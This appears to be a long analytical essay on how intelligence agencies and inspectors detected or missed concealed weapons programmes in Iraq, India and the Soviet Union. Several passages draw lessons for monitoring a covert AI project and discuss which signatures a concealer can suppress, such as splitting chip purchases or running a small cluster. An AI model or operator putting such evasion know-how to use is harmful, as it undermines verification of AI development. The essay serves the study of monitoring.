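While that team was in the country, an Iraqi defected by driving up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asking for asylum, the Los Angeles Times reported. He described a vast assembly of electromagnetic devices, and Davis and Kay say his testimony made it much easier to work out the purpose of Tarmiya and its twin. At least two other officials with detailed knowledge of the programme fled, according to the Wisconsin Project's article. In 1989, a defector had done as much to expose the Soviet biological weapons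 programme.

John Googin, a chemist who had started at the wartime calutron plant in 1944, also helped by reviewing inspection data and photographs from Iraq in 1991. According to a tribute from Y-12, he quickly picked out the places where Iraq was trying to build plants like his old one. The tribute adds that missiles then destroyed all these sites, but this is hard to reconcile with the Gulf War air raids that Davis and Kay describe, so its sequence of events may be unreliable. Even so, recognising the equipment required experience with calutrons and no insight into Iraqi strategy.

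By June, observers had seen Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large circular objects that might be parts of magnets. (India's bomb-makers were more careful in 1998 and timed their work around satellites.) Inspectors tried to enter a military site at Abu Ghraib on 23 June, but guards refused to let them in. The inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving behind the fence. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty.

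Every earlier attempt had given Iraq at least six hours' notice, but on 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a transport compound near Fallujah. Guards again kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove 30 kilometres round the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq soon declared its enrichment programmes and supplied drawings. Of all the steps in the discovery, this inspection depended most on predicting what the Iraqis would do. The prediction was very simple, because the inspectors had learned from their failed attempts that the Iraqis would move the evidence if given a few hours.

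Inspectors did not find proof that the programme was meant to build a bomb until September. Its staff had been moving their records since inspections began, and nearly every site had no documents. Intelligence led inspectors to the procurement and personnel files in Baghdad, across the street from hotels they had used for months.

### Particles that give enrichment away

Inspectors also took environmental samples in Iraq in 1991, and the IAEA counts these among the techniques behind the discovery. A laboratory can analyse a whole sample at once, but this gives only an average. If a sample holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one contains 90% uranium-235, the average is 0.81% instead of the natural 0.72%, a difference somebody could overlook or explain away. Secondary ion mass spectrometry measures the isotopes in single particles a few thousandths of a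 millimetre wide, so the one particle at 90% stands out.

Particle sampling comes close to detecting enrichment without any model of the opponent. Natural uranium is never close to 90% uranium-235, whatever the site's owner says. The method's designers need to know that enrichment plants shed particles, and a clever concealer can't change that. But inspectors must get near enough to take a sample, so the method works much better at places they already visit than at places they have never heard of. Iraq's main recourse was demolition, and the physics building at Tuwaitha disappeared altogether between the May and June inspections. Demolishing a building destroys evidence of what happened there, but it also shows inspectors where to ask questions.

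AI development leaves no such particle. The trace that is hardest to hide is heat, which is less specific because chips give it off whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

### Missing evidence becomes evidence of hiding

The discoveries of 1991 embarrassed the American intelligence agencies and shaped their view of Iraq for the next decade. Their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. It also said that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for these weapons after the invasion of 2003, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991. The WMD Commission's covering letter, as quoted by the Arms Control Association,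 said the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was seeking tubes made of a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought them better suited to 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said they were for rockets, but the CIA called this a likely "cover story". The WMD Commission said the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

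Some analysts did much better by comparing the tubes with known rockets. The IAEA and the State Department's intelligence bureau reached the same conclusion about the tubes as the Department of Energy. But expertise alone didn't guarantee a correct judgement. The US Army's specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes were poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The Department of Energy still believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

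Iraqi engineers later gave mundane explanations for the tubes' unusually tight specifications, which had looked like a sign of nuclear use. They said that the rockets were inaccurate, that a demanding superior wanted quick results, and that some engineers tightened the specifications to look effective or avoid blame. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run the earlier enrichment programme, said that building a centrifuge from the tubes would be impractical. He added that rockets, which the analysts had taken for a cover story, would have made a poor one because Iraq had trouble importing anything at all.

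The same expectation affected how officers and analysts judged human sources. Before the war, several sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but officers dismissed such reports as disinformation. Analysts trusted an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made up stories about mobile biological laboratories that matched what they already believed. Informants can replace a model of the opponent only if somebody checks their claims, and here analysts used their model of the opponent to decide which informants to trust.

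### Why Saddam behaved as if he were guilty

Saddam wanted to end the sanctions on Iraq, which gave him a reason to disarm. The Iraq Survey Group found that he also feared exposing Iraq's weakness, above all to Iran. His officials obstructed inspectors even when they had nothing incriminating to hide, because a thorough inspection would show that Iraq had no banned weapons. Saddam surprised his senior commanders in late 2002 by telling them that there were none. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, estimated that only six or seven officials had known of the decision to halt the programmes.

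Hussein Kamil, who had organised the hiding of nuclear documents and equipment after the war, defected in 1995. The government then gave inspectors papers it had long concealed. Although Iraq was being more open than before, the papers confirmed that it had lied, and inspectors became more convinced that it was still hiding weapons.

In twelve years, the American agencies did not produce a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. A senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that the idea would have been very hard to publish, even as an exercise in challenging the consensus. The commission thinks considering it would have warned policymakers but would probably not have led analysts to the truth. It also doubts that American analysts merely projected Western thinking onto Saddam, because other Arabs, evidently including his own senior commanders, also thought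 he had kept his weapons programmes. Britain's Butler review (2004) had likewise found that over-reaction to earlier errors influenced British assessments.

This is better evidence for the strategic-intelligence argument than anything in the calutron case. To interpret Iraq's obstruction correctly, an analyst had to understand why a government without banned weapons would choose to look as if it had them. No sensor or checklist would have revealed that motive, and even Iraqi generals got it wrong. But the task was to establish that no programme existed, which is different from finding a hidden one.

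### When finding nothing should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a state has a hidden programme and that it has none. A search would find an existing programme 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, then

P(programme | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23%.

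A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers the figure to 8%. But if the analysts believe the state hides things so well that a search would succeed only 2% of the time, one empty search lowers their suspicion from 50% to 49.5%, and ten lower it only to 45%. Their arithmetic is correct, but because they assume such effective concealment, empty searches barely change their estimate.

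A better method is for analysts to treat superb concealment as one possibility among several. For example, they might assign 40% to an ordinary hidden programme, 10% to a superbly hidden one and 50% to none. With the same search rates, one empty search lowers the total probability of a programme to 30%, a second to 21% and a fifth to about 15%. By then, almost all of the remaining probability is for a superbly hidden programme. The analysts can see that their estimate now depends on the initial 10% and ask what justified it.

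Much of Iraq's success in hiding its nuclear programme before 1991 came from American analysts' neglect of calutrons, the machines it used to enrich uranium. The calutron plant at Tarmiya was enormous, but the analysts misread it. They later blamed their mistake on Iraqi skill at deception and so overestimated what Iraq could hide. In 2003 they would have pointed to 1991 as evidence of that skill.

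Under Bayes' rule, it is also impossible for every outcome of a search to be evidence of a programme. The probability of a programme before the search must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If finding illicit equipment would raise suspicion, finding none must lower it, at least slightly. Analysts who would have treated an Iraqi confession about the tubes as confirmation could not consistently treat a denial as confirmation too.

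South Africa shows how a state can convince others that it no longer has nuclear weapons. It built six, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* describes how the IAEA checked that South Africa had kept nothing back. Inspectors received the history of the programme, a list of the people involved and permission to interview them. They used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day.

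The calculation relies on conservation of mass. In the Academies' illustration, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 become 4 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, with 3.6 kilograms of the uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of waste, with the other 3.5. If the waste contains less uranium-235 than the records imply, some has gone elsewhere. South Africa's accounts balanced to within 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, about 5% of its declared stock. Enough for a weapon could still have been missing, but the inspectors did not have to judge whether South African leaders were sincere. The method depended on surviving records and a government that wanted to be believed. Iraq had concealed its programme and destroyed some of the evidence, so later inspectors had much less to check.

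### How often intelligence agencies get it wrong

The overestimate of Iraq in 2003 is the best-known failure of nuclear intelligence, but it may not be typical. Alex Bollfrass, a researcher who compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies, reports in Good Authority that underestimates since the 1960s were ten times as common as overestimates. By his count, British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States recognised Israel's reactor at Dimona only at the end of 1960, at least two years after the vast excavation began.

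The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo reached nearly the opposite result. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery-Amo examined American analyses of 16 countries, found that they had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine, and blamed existing policy for distorting many of the analyses. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper that also covers 16 states, likewise finds that overestimates were much more common than underestimates, though the two may well draw on the same research.

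The studies probably disagree partly because they count different things. Bollfrass counts estimates from several governments' agencies, while Montgomery-Amo classifies countries. A country that analysts judged correctly for twenty years and then badly overestimated could add many successes to Bollfrass's count but one failure to Montgomery-Amo's. Neither study shows how many secret programmes went undetected.

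Analysts can improve with experience. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) draws on close to 200 American assessments of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. According to its abstract, nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy rose sharply between the late 1950s and the 1960s as analysts learned from their failures. After 1991 analysts again learned from failure, but they concluded that Iraq could hide almost anything.

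Bollfrass also finds that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, even when inspectors only checked nuclear material accounts at declared facilities. He thinks the inspectors' presence makes secret work harder to hide. Tuwaitha is an exception, which suggests that the benefit depends on what inspectors are allowed to examine at a site.

### Writing the hypotheses down

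Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, proposed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation too early. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, then all the significant evidence, including evidence that should exist but is missing. In a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each explanation, the analyst marks whether each pair is consistent. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, then checks how far the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.

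Applied to the aluminium tubes, a simplified table might look like this:

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| They could be made into centrifuge parts | Consistent | Consistent |
| They match rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Inconsistent, unless this is a cover story | Consistent |
| Their specifications are unusually tight | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent |
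| Iraq says they are for rockets | Consistent, if Iraq is lying | Consistent |

The first row would have helped. The CIA stressed to policymakers that all agencies agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, but this was equally true if Iraq wanted them for rockets. In the second row, an analyst who believes the rockets were a cover story will mark the cell "consistent", and the strongest evidence for rockets will no longer count against centrifuges. Filling in the table therefore still requires a judgement about how the opponent thinks. The table also doesn't help if the analyst leaves out the true explanation, as American analysts did when they never considered that Saddam might have disarmed and hidden the fact.

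Controlled tests give the method little support. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it made participants less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared intelligence analysts trained in the method with colleagues who were not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

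A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. But no opponent was trying to mislead the analysts in that exercise. Averaging also would not have corrected the 2002 estimate, because most of the agencies shared the same mistaken assumption.

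## India's 1998 nuclear tests: a concealer who had studied the detector

On 11 May 1998 India exploded nuclear devices under the Thar Desert, at its Pokhran test range, and the United States had no warning. American analysts had underestimated India's skill at hiding, the opposite of the mistake they would make with Iraq in 2002. India had not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, so it broke no promise by testing, but it hid its preparations from American satellites as carefully as a treaty violator would have. Its engineers had an unusual advantage because an American ambassador had shown their government what the satellites could see.

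### The photograph

In late 1995, American satellites picked up signs that India, which had tested a nuclear device once, in 1974, was about to test again. Burr (2013), who edited the declassified messages for the National Security Archive, describes the evidence. Cables, which analysts took to be for instruments down the test shaft, appeared to change shape between pictures. A mound of earth stood ready to cover the device once it was in the hole, and trucks and people were busy at another drilling site. None of this was conclusive. The pictures were described in one message as "clear as mud", and the cables may have looked different only because the satellite had photographed them from a new angle.

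In December 1995 the ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one of the photographs to the principal secretary of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would backfire. The New York Times broke the story on 15 December, President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test. It isn't certain that the photograph prevented a test. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be typical of Rao to let the scientists prepare a test without authorising one, and Burr thinks that is what happened.

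Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that showing India the photograph gave it an excellent understanding of the cues American analysts used. India could also learn from other sources. The press had described some of the evidence, and The Week (2018) points out that anyone can compute when a satellite will pass over a given region. But the engineers learned from the photograph which details mattered.

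### A month of ordinary-looking work

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, returned to power in March 1998 with a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Its leader, Atal Behari Vajpayee, ordered the tests in the second week of April. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) and Clark describe how the engineers and scientists hid the work. Most of their measures match something the analysts had noticed in 1995:

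| What satellites had shown in 1995 | What the Indians did in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Cables that moved between pictures | Covered the cables and replaced the desert plants on top |
| A mound of earth for the shaft | Shaped heaps of sand like the surrounding dunes |
| Trucks at work | Worked at night and returned heavy vehicles to the same parking spots by dawn |
| Crowds of people | Sent scientists in small groups, dressed in army fatigues |

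They also considered signs that no satellite could photograph. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they avoided a date in late April partly because the daughter of the Atomic Energy Commission's head was getting married on the 27th, and his absence would have raised suspicion.

Desert conditions helped India hide its preparations. Press reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists (1998) mention that wind soon wipes out tyre tracks, and that infrared sensors detect activity poorly when the daytime temperature approaches 50 °C. The range's history helped more. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, explains that Pokhran had been so busy before the decision to test that the small increase afterwards was hard to see. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection, because a program trained on pictures of Pokhran from the preceding three years would have classified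 test preparations as normal.

Informants gave no warning either. Very few officials knew of the plan, and the defence minister was not one of them. Some of the Indians who assured American diplomats that no test was coming may therefore have believed it, in which case even someone who could spot every lie would not have learned of the plan from them.

Clark adds that India drew the satellites away by staging what looked like preparations for a ballistic missile test on the other side of the country. The retired admiral who reviewed the episode for the American government, with access to the secret record, gave that story little credence. The known concealment was simple, requiring discipline and knowledge of what the analysts looked for, much of which the Americans had supplied.

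### What the Jeremiah review found

The admiral was David Jeremiah, whom the director of the CIA had asked to find out what had gone wrong. His report remains classified, but he summarised it at a press conference on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) released a transcript.

Some of the failures were in collecting intelligence. The agencies gave "rogue states" and regions with American troops priority for satellite coverage, and Jeremiah called their capacity for human intelligence seriously limited. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, says the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly.

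Analysis also failed, partly because too few people were doing it. The agencies took far more pictures than anyone could examine, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to them. Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the old material for five days, and they began to piece together signs that something was happening. He did not claim that these signs would have been obvious at the time, because much of the same activity had been going on since the early 1990s.

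Jeremiah's main criticism was that policymakers and analysts both assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave", another case of mirror-imaging. Western politicians often drop a campaign promise when they see the consequences, and testing would cost India a great deal in trade and aid. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, cites a CIA paper dated 13 April, within a week of Vajpayee's order, which suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Fair interviewed American officials in 1999 and found that many had thought India had too much to lose. One still could not understand why India had given up everything the United States was promising.

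Richelson suggests that the success of 1995 may have contributed to this confidence. If so, it hurt American intelligence in two ways, because it also showed India what to hide. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered "about equal".

### Better intentions or better pictures?

Fair argues that only the timing of the tests should have surprised anyone. Vajpayee had authorised tests during his first, 13-day government in 1996 and called them off when he saw that the government would fall. Later that year he asked Ambassador Wisner what would happen if India started underground tests, and the embassy concluded that he would favour a test. An analyst did not need special strategic skill to believe that he would order one.

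A better model of Indian intentions could not have supplied the date. It could, however, have changed how analysts read a quiet picture. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that India is preparing a test, and that a week's pictures would reveal any preparations 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If the pictures show nothing, the chance falls to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

Now suppose that India has learned what analysts look for, so the pictures would reveal preparations only 20% of the time. The same quiet pictures then lower the chance only to about 26%. Revealing a detection method makes a negative result much weaker evidence, even though the detector works as before and its output looks the same. Analysts who overlook this will relax when they shouldn't. Something like this seems to have happened. Diamond (1998) reported for the Associated Press that recent pictures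 had shown nothing unusual, so no India imagery analyst was on alert when the first clear signs appeared on the last night before the tests.

Clark draws two rules from the episode. Analysts should expect deception through any channel the opponent understands, and when a government gives an assurance, they should look for evidence of the opposite. Either rule would have helped with India. But in Iraq in 2002, the second would have reinforced the analysts' error, because Iraq's denials about the aluminium tubes were true. The rules help an analyst decide where to look, but not how much to believe if the search finds nothing.

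More frequent imagery would probably have given hours of warning at most. The engineers lowered the first device into its shaft on 10 May and sealed the last shaft at 7:30 the next morning, for a test at 9. Wind blowing towards inhabited areas then delayed the test until mid-afternoon. Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the one analyst assigned to the site apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions and was still waiting for a review when India announced the tests. This is hard to reconcile with Diamond's account, but in both versions the pictures existed and nobody acted on them in time. More pictures would have helped little without more people to read them. Pictures taken at times the engineers could not compute might have helped more, since the engineers had to know when to stop work and park the trucks.

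Warning might not have prevented the tests. Jeremiah thought that nobody could have talked India out of them. Warning did not stop Pakistan from testing less than three weeks later. Pakistan made little effort to disguise its preparations, according to Physics Today (1998), and the Pentagon's spokesman said that the United States had watched them very closely and that Clinton had been in contact with Pakistan's prime minister about five times (Nautilus Institute, *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28*, 1998).

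### What the seismometers recorded

The explosions ended the concealment. *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (Kvaerna, 1998) gives the explosion of 11 May a magnitude of 5.0 and lists 50 stations of the international monitoring network that recorded it. The seismologists van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, call the waveforms unmistakably explosive. Interpreting the waveforms required no theory of Indian politics, and outsiders could also use them to check India's claims about yield. India claimed a total of about 55 kilotons for three simultaneous explosions, but the seismic signal suggested about 12, with a plausible range from 5 to 25.

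On 13 May India announced two more tests, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, and the network recorded nothing. Background noise explains why. The ground always trembles slightly, and a seismometer can detect a distant explosion only if its waves are stronger than that trembling. Each whole unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in the size of the waves. The best-placed station, at Nilore in Pakistan, about 700 kilometres from Pokhran, had recorded the first waves of 11 May at 937 times the noise, or almost exactly three units above it. An event of magnitude 2.0 at the same place would therefore have roughly equalled the noise.

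Kvaerna used this kind of calibration to estimate the largest event that could have gone undetected at the announced time. With 90% confidence, the limit was magnitude 2.4, or 2.9 without the Nilore data. Unannounced events are harder to detect. The network's usual test requires a signal four times the noise at three stations, which for Pokhran meant a magnitude of about 3.5. Knowing where and when to look improved the sensitivity by about one magnitude unit, so suspecting a particular site helps even when detection is purely physical.

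Van der Vink and colleagues estimate that an explosion of just 0.01 kilotons should have shown up at Nilore, or 0.1 kilotons if loose sand had muffled it, whereas India had claimed 0.8 kilotons. They conclude that India overstated the tests or that others misunderstood the claim. Some opponents of the test ban treaty concluded instead that cheats could expect small tests to go undetected. A dozen specialists told Science that the network should easily have detected explosions of the claimed size, even though its designers had aimed only at 1 kiloton. The specialists have the stronger argument about 13 May. The opponents are still right that a sufficiently small explosion would escape detection, and understanding India better would not help analysts detect it.

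Pakistan's first nuclear test showed that a state gains little by shutting off a nearby monitoring station. The station at Nilore stopped transmitting two hours before the test, which served as a warning, and 65 other stations recorded the explosion.

People who think they know what an opponent is doing can still misread a signature that survives concealment. In August 1997 satellites saw what looked like test preparations on the Russian island of Novaya Zemlya, and on 16 August seismometers recorded an event of magnitude 3.5. The United States told Russia that it had probably carried out a nuclear test. Van der Vink and colleagues explain that the event was an earthquake under the sea, more than 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists estimate distance from the delay between the fast and slow waves, at about 8 kilometres per second of delay. The earthquake and the test site happened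 to be almost equally far from the Finnish station on which the American analysts relied. Data from a second Finnish station, which the analysts did not use, placed the event at least 80 kilometres from the site. The international data centre's routine procedure, which did not select stations to fit a suspicion, would have cleared Russia within hours.

### Which signatures survive being understood

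The clues that India hid in 1998 came from its engineers' work habits. Parking a truck in its old spot takes almost no effort and does not weaken the bomb, so once the engineers knew that analysts looked at trucks, they could remove that clue. The seismic wave, however, comes from the explosion itself. A tester who understands seismometers can muffle the explosion or make it smaller, but both options restrict what the test can achieve.

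India's case therefore strongly supports the premise that a capable concealer plans around the detector, but gives much less support to the claim that the detector must plan equally well. Analysts lacked a simple model that their superiors could have written down in 1996: the BJP intended to conduct a nuclear test, and India knew what US satellite images showed.

An AI project's heat is like the seismic wave, because the operator can only disguise the heat's purpose, as the builders of the cold store did. Power draw is a mixed case, because the operator needs electricity but can generate it privately and partly reshape the fluctuations in its use. Purchases are mostly like the parked trucks, since a buyer who knows what looks suspicious can split an order or send it through another company, much as Iraq disguised its magnet parts. Components that the project needs in bulk and that few factories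 make are the exception. All these signatures are weaker in smaller projects, and a small enough cluster of chips would be as undetectable as a one-ton explosion.

A treaty inspectorate could not keep its main methods secret, because the parties would have negotiated them. Its designers should therefore assume that the concealer knows those methods, and rely mainly on signatures that are hard to suppress. Intelligence agencies can keep other clues secret, but they face Wisner's choice whenever they confront a suspect with the evidence. Jeremiah still thought the disclosures had been worthwhile, because they had probably averted a test in 1995 or 1996. He added that the agencies then needed to look for new indicators, and that they did not have to reveal everything they had.

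## The Soviet biological weapons programme: an anomaly explained away, then a defector

India's engineers had to keep their secret for about a month, but the Soviet Union hid most of a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people for some fifteen years. The programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention at the outset, but the convention did not provide for inspections.

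In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which developed and produced biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. According to Christopher Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), it probably employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000 people at its own facilities.

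These sites had nothing as conspicuous as the huge power supply that revealed Iraq's calutron halls, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons. Davis mentions that Iraq quickly completed its own anthrax and botulinum factory with equipment from nominally civilian facilities, including some that made vaccines.

Biopreparat also had cover stories for its own staff. It told most of them that their institute did civilian work, and others that it did defensive research, which the convention allows. Only a small group officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with a staff of 4,200, about 30 people had the necessary clearance. Many others probably guessed, and one of the programme's senior scientists later scoffed at the idea that anyone could have failed to.

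### An outbreak with an innocent explanation

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling spores. The affected district lay beside Compound 19, a military microbiology site.

The first reports reached the West in October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA initially thought the evidence too weak to blame a biological weapons store. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

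In March 1980 the *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department has since published, concluded that an accident at the military site had caused an outbreak of what was probably pulmonary anthrax. It also noted that Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics but had said nothing about this one. Noticing the anomaly had therefore required a rumour, some old pictures and a comparison with normal practice, but not a subtle theory of Soviet strategy. However, nobody had seen the significance of the pictures until they heard the rumour and knew where to look.

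That same month the Soviet government told the American embassy that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Three Soviet physicians gave the fullest version of this account in April 1988, to more than 200 American scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson (1988) summarises it in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. According to the physicians, a processing plant had failed to sterilise a 29-ton lot of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March. The first animal fell ill four days later. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. Ninety-six people caught anthrax, 79 of them in the intestinal form, and 64 people died. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at a ceramics factory, where infected meat had gone on sale on 8 April. The physicians also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

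Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who in 1980 had advised the American government on the outbreak, called this account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". He had good reasons. The Sverdlovsk region had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states in 1952. Doctors can hardly tell inhaled anthrax from intestinal anthrax by symptoms. An American scientist working in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual.

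The timing also seemed to be evidence against an accident. People had kept falling ill for six weeks, but specialists believed that inhaled anthrax produced symptoms within two to six days, so a single cloud of spores should not have been making people ill in mid-May. American analysts noticed the same problem and supposed that a second wave of victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks, but this work was no longer part of the discussion. Better insight into Soviet leaders would not have corrected the mistake about how soon symptoms appear.

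Meselson's distrust of the intelligence agencies also had a basis. In the same years, they accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin known as yellow rain, and investigations he took part in did not substantiate the accusation. So analysts who expected the Soviet Union to cheat were right about Sverdlovsk and apparently wrong about yellow rain. Expecting cheating in general can help analysts catch more real violations, but it also leads to more false alarms.

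### The wind on 2 April

In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said the KGB had admitted that the outbreak had a military cause. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned the following year. The team included a physician who had helped treat the victims and had taken part in the earlier talks in Moscow.

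The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, and the gravestones in the part of a cemetery that the city had reserved for anthrax victims. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. Relatives and friends could say where victims had worked and what they had been doing in early April. Wind readings from the city's airport were in an archive in Colorado.

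The team tabulated 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. It knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived inside the strip. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

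Five patients who lived and normally worked elsewhere helped to establish the date. They had attended army reserve classes at the base next to Compound 19, and the first class was on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening that day, but in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday.

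The meat story could explain the cluster at the ceramics factory. But to explain the whole pattern, infected meat and feed would have had to reach people and animals along a single line downwind from a military laboratory. The autopsies also contradicted the meat story. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports the pathologists' evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores.

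One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the site than farther away. The team answered it with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. Leaving out the height of the release, the dose at ground level along the middle of the cloud's path is

*D* = *Q* / (π *u* *σ*ʸ *σ*ᶻ),

where *Q* is the number of spores released, *u* is the wind speed, and *σ*ʸ and *σ*ᶻ measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose in the middle falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud also becomes about ten times as wide, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4. Many people farther away could each have inhaled a small dose.

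The method was much less informative about the size of the leak. About 2% of the workers in the factory's pipe workshop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, had died. One set of animal data implies that inhaling nine spores would kill 2% of people. At that dose, the leak would have been about 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. Different data and assumptions give 150 times as much, nearly a gram. American defence analysts had estimated as much as 10 kilograms.

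The difference mattered because a tiny leak could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. Meselson and colleagues had found where the cloud came from, but wrote that nobody had yet established what Compound 19 was doing. According to Wampler and Blanton, the answer came from people who had worked in the programme, who said that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent.

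Meselson's team could disprove the meat story without outthinking the officials who had invented it. In 1988 he had their account and no independent way to check it, but by 1994 he had addresses, dates and wind readings. Investigators can also list many of the warning signs in advance. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out that natural anthrax is almost always caught through the skin, so inhaled anthrax should itself arouse suspicion. But the investigators got access thirteen years after the leak, when the state that had hidden it no longer existed, and a covert AGI project could finish in far less time.

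### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. In 1992 a former deputy head of Biopreparat, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of its activities.

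Soviet officials kept lying after Pasechnik had gone. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) draws on internal Kremlin documents to describe the deception. In December 1989 officials decided to keep claiming that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural. After the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, a Politburo member sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

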